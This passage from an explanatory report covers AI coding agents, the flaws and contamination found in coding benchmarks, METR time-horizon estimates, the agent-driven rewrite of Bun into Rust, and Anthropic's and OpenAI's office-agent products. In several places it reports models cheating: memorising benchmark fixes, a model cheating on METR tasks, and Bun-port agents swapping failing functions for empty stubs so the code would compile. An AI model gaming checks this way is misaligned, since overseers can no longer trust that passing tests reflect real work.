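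Lambert also argued that these agents would do far more than write code, because writing and running programs is a way of operating a whole computer. He gave one all his articles, about 400,000 tokens of text, so that it could look for relevant passages when he wrote a new post. He called the project "very underbaked", but the agent found something useful for that post. This is a small piece of evidence from an enthusiast, and the experiment by Ivanov and colleagues, in which a coding agent created sales orders and invoices, is a better test of the idea, though it covered simple jobs.

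The companies describe their plans in similar terms. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI had always wanted to build a "super-assistant" that gets things done. Felix Rieseberg, who leads engineering for Cowork, described its market as anyone who has to work on a computer. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head for the Americas, told Ghaffary that models could really change how people work in a few areas, and that "Code happened to be the first one."

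These people all have something to sell, but Anthropic has also staked a great deal of money on being right. It has commitments of about $901 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects about half of that to fall due by the end of 2030. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue every year to recover that spending. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic values the world's knowledge work in 2025 at more than $40 trillion. AI companies could expect to earn only part of that, but a market of that size could more plausibly pay for the computing than programmers alone could.

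### Was coding just easy to measure and easy to sell?

Some of the evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the companies chose coding because they could easily measure progress in it and find customers for it. The automatic checks that make code good training material also produce scores that a company can advertise. Kan and colleagues report that such scores attract heavy spending, including a Google budget of at least $100 million in 2025 for science questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They suggest two explanations for the spending, that practice on these questions carries over to other uses and that managers want a single number to prove they are doing their job.

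Companies are also selective about which coding scores they promote. In February 2026, OpenAI urged the industry to use a test called SWE-bench Pro. When it released GPT-5.5 in April, it featured a different test prominently and put the SWE-bench Pro result, which trailed that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, at the bottom of the announcement. A coding score can therefore influence what a company shows customers even when it is a poor measure of how useful the product is to them.

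Ease of measurement explains only part of the shift. Exam questions are at least as easy to mark as software, and Google spent heavily on them, yet no business like Claude Code grew out of exam answers. Programmers were willing to pay for help with their work and, as Ghaffary points out, they adopt new technology sooner than people in most other professions.

Anthropic's own comparison suggests that agents are no harder to sell to other customers than to programmers. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the company as saying that adoption of Cowork "outpaced" that of Claude Code at the same stage. But Cowork had a much easier start. Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion two months before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and about $9 billion by the time Cowork followed in January 2026, so the company could offer Cowork to many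 more existing customers.

The figure of less than $75 a month for Enterprise users without Claude Code is evidence to the contrary. It covers both people who only chat with Claude and those who use Cowork, so it may understate what an office agent can earn. Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter, found the results in the prospectus's customer stories impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences but weak in other industries. A company normally picks its best examples for a prospectus, so the weak ones count against it. But these are only a handful of cases, and most of these customers cannot have used Cowork for more than a few months.

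### How competitors responded

In September 2025, Lambert thought Claude Code with Anthropic's best model was the strongest coding agent, with Codex close behind. Codex came with a $20-a-month plan, while using Anthropic's best model in Claude Code required a plan of $100 a month or more. OpenAI had just released GPT-5-Codex, a version of its main model specialised for coding agents. Lambert believed Anthropic had committed fully to code, while OpenAI also had to fund ChatGPT for nearly one billion users.

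Anthropic pulled further ahead that November with a new model, Opus 4.5. Its popularity spread beyond software engineers in December. Kan and colleagues write that OpenAI's coding models were not among the best by most measures for about six months, until GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026. Nearly all the engineers at SemiAnalysis had used Claude until then, but most began alternating between Claude and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given the firm early access to GPT-5.5, but the firm's praise for the model is more credible because it admits to a reputation for promoting Claude.

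In March 2026, OpenAI was already completing a plan to focus on coding and business customers and cut back side projects, according to the Hindustan Times article. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described a "fundamental switch" in how businesses had used AI over the previous 30 days. Traffic to Codex had grown eightfold in about two months, and an unexpected jump in mid-March caused technical problems.

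News Anyway (2026) reports that OpenAI then merged its ChatGPT and Codex teams on 16 May under its president, Greg Brockman. Its source for this is Digital Applied rather than OpenAI, so the date and details are uncertain. The change to the product is better supported, because News Anyway cites Business Insider's report that OpenAI put Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and added a setting called Work, which can change files on a computer and operate a web browser by itself.

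Other developers also turned to coding. In the three months before late April 2026, Kan and colleagues counted at least one new coding model from a major developer every week. Google advertised Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding agents or long tasks, and Chinese developers advertised GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 for the same uses. Meta released Muse Spark during the same period. DeepSeek made its V4 models free to download and tested them on office tasks, Chinese writing and web searches as well as code. Kan and colleagues expected V4 to be the cheapest alternative to the leading commercial models, but not to match them.

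Cursor depended on models from companies that sold competing coding agents. It could hardly match a $200 plan that included $1,000 worth of tokens if it had to buy those tokens from the company offering the plan. Cursor's revenue was still growing in March 2026, despite many predictions that Claude Code and Codex would put it out of business. By then it also had its own coding model, Composer 2, and its head, Michael Truell, was describing a broader aim of helping developers build "the factory that creates their software".

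Anthropic moved its products in the same direction as OpenAI. In September 2026 it began merging Cowork with Claude.ai, its chat service, so that a user can ask a simple question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. Lambert had predicted a year earlier that coding agents would move back into the chat window, but he expected this to take a few years.

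## How well do current models code and carry out long tasks?

Current models can fix most small, well-described bugs in existing software. The best of them also complete about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person around 16 hours. Their code is less often good enough to use without changes, and a 50% success rate is far too low for anyone who doesn't plan to check the results. The test scores behind these claims also have serious flaws. OpenAI withdrew its support from two of the best-known coding tests within five months in 2026.

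### What a score on SWE-bench Verified means

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. They were selected from SWE-bench, a larger test that appeared in 2023. According to Kan and colleagues, SWE-bench's developers started with about 93,000 changes that the projects had accepted into their official code. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with a test that failed on the old code. Nobody checked these problems by hand, and many turned out to be unfair. In 2024, OpenAI hired programmers to review 1,699 of them, with three people reading each one, and kept 500.

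Scoring works as it did in the training task about the calendar bug. The agent's patch, meaning its set of changes to the code, succeeds only if it passes every hidden test. The model's score is the percentage of problems it solves this way, and how well the code is written doesn't affect it.

In early 2025, the best models solved between 40% and 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a record of 80.9% in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Because progress had slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

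They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One issue was a request for a program that draws diagrams of code to take account of Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the issue, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the issue. For example, the original fix for one issue repaired three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the issue described only one.

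OpenAI audited only problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, after earlier estimating an error rate of only 5–10%. If nobody could solve those 82 problems from the issue text alone, an agent could score at most about 84% without cheating, and the record was already close to that.

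Some models had also seen the answers, because the problems come from public projects that AI companies use as training material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting, `edit_only`, that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the problems, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of original fixes. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

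OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. Nobody knows how much of the earlier rise came from memorization. Nonetheless, Kan and colleagues consider it meaningful that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later beat the old scores by more than 10%. That would put its score well above 84%, so either the model guessed or remembered some details missing from the issues, or OpenAI was too quick to call those problems unsolvable.

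### Why OpenAI also gave up on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer, and some come from private projects that models are less likely to have seen in training. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In July, OpenAI audited this test too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

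The audit used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them to be broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

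Such weak tests raise the score and overly strict ones lower it, so we can't tell from a score of 80.3% on a test with 30% broken tasks what share of the jobs a model did properly. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

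A change of harness can also raise a score even if the model stays the same. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, they scored significantly higher. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project's later history, which prevents models from copying answers from those two sources, but they can still repeat answers they have memorised.

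The tasks in Terminal-Bench, another widely used test, can be anything someone can do at a command line, such as cracking a password-protected file or building the core of the Linux operating system from source code. Because they aren't limited to old bug fixes, they are closer to the range of things a coding agent does for its users. But many contributors write the tasks and checks, so the score's reliability depends on the quality of those checks.

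### Would the project accept the code?

Code that passes every test can still be unwelcome in a project, because people have to read it, maintain it and build on it for years. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a change, and maintainers decide which changes go into a project.) The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They judged that roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

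Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The estimate that half would be rejected already includes this adjustment. On the same scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests.

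Some of the rejected patches were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the reported fault, or broke something else that the tests did not cover. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly grew, but many failures moved from the most serious kind, failing the tests, to the mildest, poor code quality.

The comparison is hard on the models because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. But the study was lenient in not requiring the agents to write proper tests for their own changes, and the original human fixes in the sample were small, averaging about 17 changed lines. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and agents have improved since. According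 to Kan and colleagues, by April 2026 the engineers at SemiAnalysis were complaining more about the style, design and speed of the agents' work than about whether the code ran.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark to test whether maintainers would accept an agent's patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' own maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists the faults that would make them refuse a patch, and a patch with any of these faults gets zero. Other patches are scored on weighted criteria, such as readability. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault.

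| Model | Diamond (50 hardest tasks) | Main (100 hardest) | Extended (all 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

At the launch in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and used up to four times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the best current score is probably higher.

The Diamond figure of 13.4% covers only the hardest third of the tasks. Because the three sets are nested, their averages imply that Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks (2 × 34.3 − 13.4) and about 87% on the easiest 50 (3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3), assuming that the same settings worked best on each set. The Diamond score is also lower than the share of acceptable patches, because a patch that a maintainer would merge can still lose points for style.

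The standard is strict. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the screen. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will be saved there. The maintainer considered this a reason to refuse the patch, though it wouldn't matter to someone who needed the program for only an afternoon.

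Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in buyers worrying about code quality. It keeps FrontierCode's tasks secret so that models cannot memorise them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them for the kind of flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro, but this is Cognition's own measurement.

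### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR uses a measure called the time horizon to estimate how large a job someone can hand to an agent, which is hard to judge from the percentage of a fixed set of problems it solves. METR times skilled people on tasks of very different lengths, most of them in software, and has an agent attempt the same tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The agent's own working time does not count. It may finish a 16-hour task in one hour, or spend three hours on a ten-minute task and fail.

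METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, close to 100% for very short tasks and close to zero for very long ones. It relates success to the logarithm of the task's length, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight hours to sixteen. If t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

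The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (h / t)^b.

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. The calculation here takes the first figure as exactly 16 hours, or 960 minutes, and assumes that the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length raised to a power b. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (960 / 186)^b = 4 and b is about 0.845. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which gives a horizon of 960 / 19^(1/0.845), or about 29 minutes. The other values are calculated the same way.

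| Success rate | Odds | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4 minutes |

On this curve, someone who needs the agent to be right 99 times out of 100 could therefore give it only about four minutes' worth of work at a time.

Only the first two rows come from METR. The others are extrapolated from an unstable estimate. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it gives 16 hours as a minimum. If the 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter, and the horizon would drop to about 19 minutes at 95% and less than two minutes at 99%. The real figures could also be much better. The curve must keep the same shape throughout, so failures on long tasks affect its predictions for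 short ones, even if the agent almost never fails at those. Measuring a 99% success rate directly would take a great many attempts and nearly perfect scoring. If 2% of the tasks had a faulty check that rejected correct work, even a flawless agent would score only 98%.

Cheating makes the estimate still less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was either 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of a person's work) or more than 270 hours (nearly seven weeks), depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR does not regard either figure as robust. The gap is probably so wide because the few very long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If cheating counts as success on those tasks, the curve hardly declines over the range of task lengths that METR can test, and the crossing point lies far beyond the longest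 task.

### A hundred steps without a mistake

Long tasks are harder partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent will complete the whole job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will complete the job about 90% of the time. An improvement per step too small for most users to notice would turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. On a job of 1,000 steps, however, the better agent would also succeed only about 37% of the time.

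Real agents can do better than this because they can correct their mistakes. The agent with the receipts made two errors but repaired both before they affected the spreadsheet. Suppose an agent still goes wrong in 1% of its steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten of these errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected error, and it completes the 100-step job 90% of the time.

This depends on the agent finding out that something is wrong. The missing program produced an error message, but the euros in a column of dollars did not. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so an agent that misunderstands the request at the beginning may carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still deliver something useless.

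METR's figures for Mythos Preview don't fit the simple calculation either. If independent mistakes were the only cause of failure, a model with a 50% chance of success on 16-hour tasks would have an 80% chance on tasks of about 5 hours 9 minutes. METR's curve reaches 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes, so the model fails at moderately long tasks more often than independent mistakes alone would explain. One likely reason is that some of these tasks need a skill the model lacks, in which case shortening them would not help much.

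### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

A project from May 2026 shows how much coding agents can do by correcting their mistakes when nearly every error is visible. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how agents translated more than half a million lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is an employee describing the company's own model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

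Bun had persistent memory faults. In Zig, the programmer has to release each piece of memory once the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release it twice, the program may crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could have done nothing else for Bun's users, and he says they would never have done it.

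He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's constructions in Rust, which produced a written guide for the agents. After a trial on three files, he put as many as 64 agents to work on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. At their fastest, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

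The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a queue of jobs. Once the program could start, they moved on to Bun's own tests. Tests failed in 972 files on the first full run and in only 23 two days later. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the new version. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the work would have cost about $165,000.

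Three years of an engineer's work is roughly 6,000 hours, several hundred times the 16-hour horizon of Mythos Preview. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because no agent attempted the whole job. Sumner divided it into thousands of small jobs, such as translating one file or removing one error, and every result went through at least one check. He also spent most of the eleven days watching the output and changing the agents' instructions. Early on, agents sharing the same folder undid each other's work. Later, when their task was to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that caused errors with empty ones. This let the code compile without doing the job, much like reward hacking. Instead of repairing the results by hand, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, which stopped appearing within hours.

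### What the test suite contributed

Bun would have been a far worse candidate for this kind of port without its test suite, which on one version of Linux has 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and test Bun from the outside by running programs on it. The same tests could therefore be run on both the Zig and Rust versions, which, as Willison (2026) points out, allowed a harness to automate much of the port. The results showed the agents where the new program behaved differently from the old one and gave Sumner a clear point at which to stop. He checked that the tests were really running, and reports that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

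Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, doubts in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that this was enough. He asks why Bun had so many bugs in the first place if the tests can catch everything, and he describes the new version as "1 million lines of unreviewed slop". AI reviewed all of the code and Sumner read much of it, but no human read every line.

Kelley's objection holds for new behaviour and for anything the tests do not cover, but it is weaker for a translation. The tests mainly had to show that the Rust version did what the Zig version did, and the agents could also compare each new file with the old one. Rust's compiler could catch some of the memory faults that the tests had missed for years, but about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks where the programmer switches off some of the compiler's safety checks, often to work with parts of Bun written in other languages.

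By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced. All had passed the tests, and his team had fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary action was inside a check that Rust keeps in the version programmers use for testing but removes from the finished program, so the action disappeared too. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

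Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, though it includes only the faults people had found. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, had struggled with memory leaks and lost connections in the old version and reports that the Rust version handled both perfectly. Sumner's team released the Rust version to all users as *Bun 1.4* (2026) on 20 August. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed two weeks later and fixed 202 issues, some of which may have come from the port and others from new features or the original code.

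In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what another team would need to repeat the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, extremely robust tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. He believes a team with the first two would probably succeed. Many companies have an old program they would like to replace, but few tests for it and nobody left who remembers why it works the way it does. Their agents could write the missing tests, but someone would first have to decide which of the program's behaviors are intended and which are bugs.

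## How were coding agents turned into products for people who do not program?

Anthropic and OpenAI turned their coding agents into products for people who do not program mainly by changing what the user sees. They kept the model, the agent loop and the command line, and built an ordinary app around them with a ready-made sandbox and links to services such as email and calendars. They later moved much of the work to their own servers, and combined the agents' ability to write code with an older method in which an agent looks at a screen and clicks.

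### Taxes, theatre tickets and tomato plants

When Anthropic released Claude Code, it expected developers to write software with it. They did, but they quickly began using it for almost everything else too, according to *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing the product of that name. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reports that people who had never programmed used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* describes how the company's own marketing and data staff bypassed its chatbot and used Claude Code for jobs with many steps, such as building tools or mining data.

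These people were using a product that was not meant for them. Willison had been saying for some time that Claude Code was a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He argues in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026) that it only needed an interface without a terminal and a name that would not scare people away. Nolan (2026) also says in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that the name and the programmers' interface put off other users.

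Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Nolan that his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely by using Claude Code. The short time is plausible because Anthropic already had the difficult parts. Cowork runs on the same foundations as Claude Code, which developers had been using and testing for almost a year.

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, an early version it was still testing on customers. At first, only Mac users who paid $100 or $200 a month for the Max plan could try it. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got access on 16 January, businesses on 23 January and Windows users on 10 February.

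By then, many workers and managers were complaining about "workslop", AI-generated work so full of mistakes that correcting it takes more time than the tool saves. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic responded that Cowork has the same architecture as Claude Code, which engineers would not trust if they constantly had to correct its work. But engineers can check code by running tests, and there are no such tests for a budget, so their trust in Claude Code is weak evidence that Cowork's budgets will be right.

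### What Cowork kept and what it changed

On launch day, Willison gave Cowork a folder of unfinished blog posts. He asked it to find the drafts he had started in the last three months, check that he had not published them, and suggest the ones closest to ready. The agent found 46 files by running a command, searched his website 44 times and recommended three drafts. Willison was happy with the answer, although one of the three was a set of instructions that had already appeared elsewhere and was never meant for his blog.

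A programmer would have recognised all of this from Claude Code. Most of the differences were in the presentation and the default settings.

| Part | Claude Code in a terminal | Cowork at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model and loop | Claude calls tools until it has finished | The same |
| Place of work | Usually a repository | Any folder the user chooses |
| Commands | The user sees them in the terminal | The app puts them in a section the user can open, with a description in plain English |
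| Progress | A running log | A checklist beside the conversation, with lists of the files in use and the finished documents |
| Sandbox | The user has to know about it and configure it | The app sets it up |
| Supplied skills | – | Instructions for making documents, presentations and other files |

The plain-English descriptions can help users catch mistakes in commands they can't read. Willison had asked for drafts he *started* in the last three months, but the command selected files he had *changed* in that period, so it would also have listed an old draft with one recent correction. The description read "Find draft files modified in the last 90 days", so an attentive user could have noticed the difference. This only works if the description is accurate, and the same model writes both the description and the command.

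Moving agents from code repositories to ordinary folders made their mistakes harder to undo. A programmer can usually go back to an earlier version of a repository, but most people's folders have no such history. Anthropic warned at the launch of Cowork that it could delete files if a user told it to or if it misunderstood an instruction. Anthropic added protection against deletions after a user lost files by accident.

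Willison noticed that the agent's commands referred to his folder as `/sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts`, and guessed that the app had made the folder available inside an enclosed environment. He had Claude Code examine the app, and it found that Cowork downloads a complete Linux system and starts it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, written for company administrators, any command or program that Claude writes runs inside the virtual machine, while the agent loop runs outside it, directly on the user's computer. The loop can fetch web pages and read and write files, but the app's permission rules limit its file access to folders the user has connected. If the agent with the 40 receipts had been working in Cowork, it would have installed the missing text-recognition program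 in the virtual machine without changing the Mac's own software.

Willison concluded that Cowork was regular Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox that people could use without knowing what a sandbox is. He called it a really smart product.

### Connectors and skills

Besides files in a folder, most office work involves email, calendars, shared documents and customer records, which an agent reaches through connectors. A service such as Gmail or Slack offers the agent a list of actions, for example searching messages or creating a calendar entry. The user signs in and decides what to allow. The harness adds the list to the prompt, and the model can then request an action the same way it requests a command. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic published in 2024 so that a service can describe its actions once and work with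 many agents.

Connectors again give the agent a fixed set of tools with built-in checks, but it can still use the command line for questions those tools do not cover.

For a long time, agents could read from a connected service more easily than they could exchange files with it. Anthropic began to change this in November 2026 with a beta feature that, according to its *Release notes*, lets Claude send files to a connected app and save files the app offers. TechRadar's *Claude can now join your weekly meeting to take notes* describes another addition from that month, interactive connectors, which open the full version of a program such as Adobe's or HubSpot's inside Claude. The user and Claude can then work on the same document, though Claude needs the user's approval to act there.

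While a connector gives an agent access to a service, a skill gives it instructions for a recurring kind of task. A skill is mostly plain text, sometimes with a few ready-made programs. The harness shows the model a one-line description of each skill and loads the rest only when a task requires it, which saves space in the context window. A skill for expense reports might tell the agent to convert foreign amounts into dollars and mark every row it converts. With that instruction, the agent would probably not have put euros in the dollar column. Writing a skill requires no programming, but the writer has to know what can go wrong in the task, such as receipts in foreign currencies.

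In February 2026, Anthropic let Cowork users write standing instructions. Users can describe their job or preferred tone for every session, and add separate instructions for a particular folder. The instructions are also useful for a rule such as "do not change the originals", which Cowork might lose track of in a long conversation. Programmers had long kept such notes in their repositories.

OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "plugin" differently. OpenAI's plugins connect ChatGPT to other services, much like Anthropic's connectors. Anthropic uses the word for a package of skills and connectors for a type of work, such as law or finance.

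### From the user's computer to the cloud

At first, Cowork worked only while the user's computer was on. Someone who wanted a summary of new customer complaints every morning at seven had to leave a laptop running overnight. On 7 July 2026, Anthropic released Cowork on the web and on phones and began running tasks on its own servers. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that these tasks continue after the user closes the computer. Heath (2026), in *Anthropic gets closer to an AI super app*, considers this the most important part of the July update because scheduled tasks could then run while the computer was off.

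The cloud version also opened Cowork to employees whose companies don't let them install software, but it gave Claude access to less than the desktop app did. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* describes the desktop app as the full version because Claude can use local files and the user's own browser there. If Claude needs a decision while the user is away from the desk, the question appears on their phone.

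Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chatbot in September and extended the change to business customers on the Enterprise plan on 23 October. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), every conversation now begins as a chat, and when a request requires running code or working with files, Claude continues in the cloud and returns the finished document. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to turn on the merged product by default for existing Enterprise customers on 16 November.

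An executive at the consultancy Quantium, quoted by Anthropic, said customers had been asking which Claude to use for what. They no longer have to choose, but this means they don't decide when a conversation becomes a job for an agent. That affects their bill, because an agent uses far more tokens than a chat. At the same time, Anthropic introduced an "Efficient mode" to help Enterprise administrators manage usage.

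On the Pro and Max plans, Anthropic now runs Cowork on the user's computer only for tasks that began there before 6 October 2026. The virtual machine that Willison found on his Mac therefore handled individual subscribers' new tasks for less than nine months. Businesses with existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally. Even when Cowork runs locally, the harness has to send whatever the model reads to the servers where the model runs, so documents do not stay entirely on the user's computer.

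### From Codex to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI reached a similar product in more steps. Codex had been a command-line tool since April 2025 and got a desktop app in February 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June about a fifth of Codex users were knowledge workers. They mostly used it to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, and some built small tools that they would once have needed an engineer to build. Like Anthropic, OpenAI thus had evidence that people would use a programmer's product for other work if it was good enough.

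OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in April that companies could set up agents for teams to share. The agents handled recurring tasks, such as preparing reports, within limits set by the organisation. They ran on Codex, but employees could use them without opening it. They replaced GPTs, OpenAI's earlier customised chatbots.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July, two days after Anthropic put Cowork on the web. Reuters described it as a direct response to Cowork, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Just Turned ChatGPT Into Your New Coworker*. ChatGPT Work runs on Codex technology and came out with a new model, GPT-5.6. In *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI suggests that people try it on a task they already know well, such as explaining why a department has missed its monthly budget. This is sensible because a user who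 knows the answer can judge the result.

OpenAI also merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app with three settings, called Chat, Work and Codex. Developers can make Codex the setting that opens first and keep its old icon. In Work, users connect services from a directory of plugins and can type "@" to name one in a request. Scheduled Tasks run once, at regular times or when something happens, such as an email arriving with comments on a presentation. Sites turns the results into a web page or a small web app without the user having to see any code, and ChatGPT can update it when the underlying figures change.

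The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* says it is hard to tell what is new in ChatGPT Work. It calls the product mostly a rebranding of Codex for knowledge work, because scheduled tasks, plugins and the ability to operate a computer already existed in ChatGPT or Codex. It also notes that OpenAI's 2023 attempt at plugins failed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said that they "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready."

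The Decoder is probably right about the individual functions. But Cowork had also started as a repackaged coding agent, and each launch changed who could use such an agent. The new desktop app was free to download and included Work on every plan, even the free one. People who had never heard of Codex could find it in an app they already used to ask questions.

ChatGPT Work is also meant to work for longer without stopping. When Ars Technica tested the agent in OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, in 2025, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes (*OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, 2026). OpenAI says the new agent can work on a project for hours, and on the same day it announced that it would discontinue Atlas as a separate product.

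### Agents that look at the screen and click

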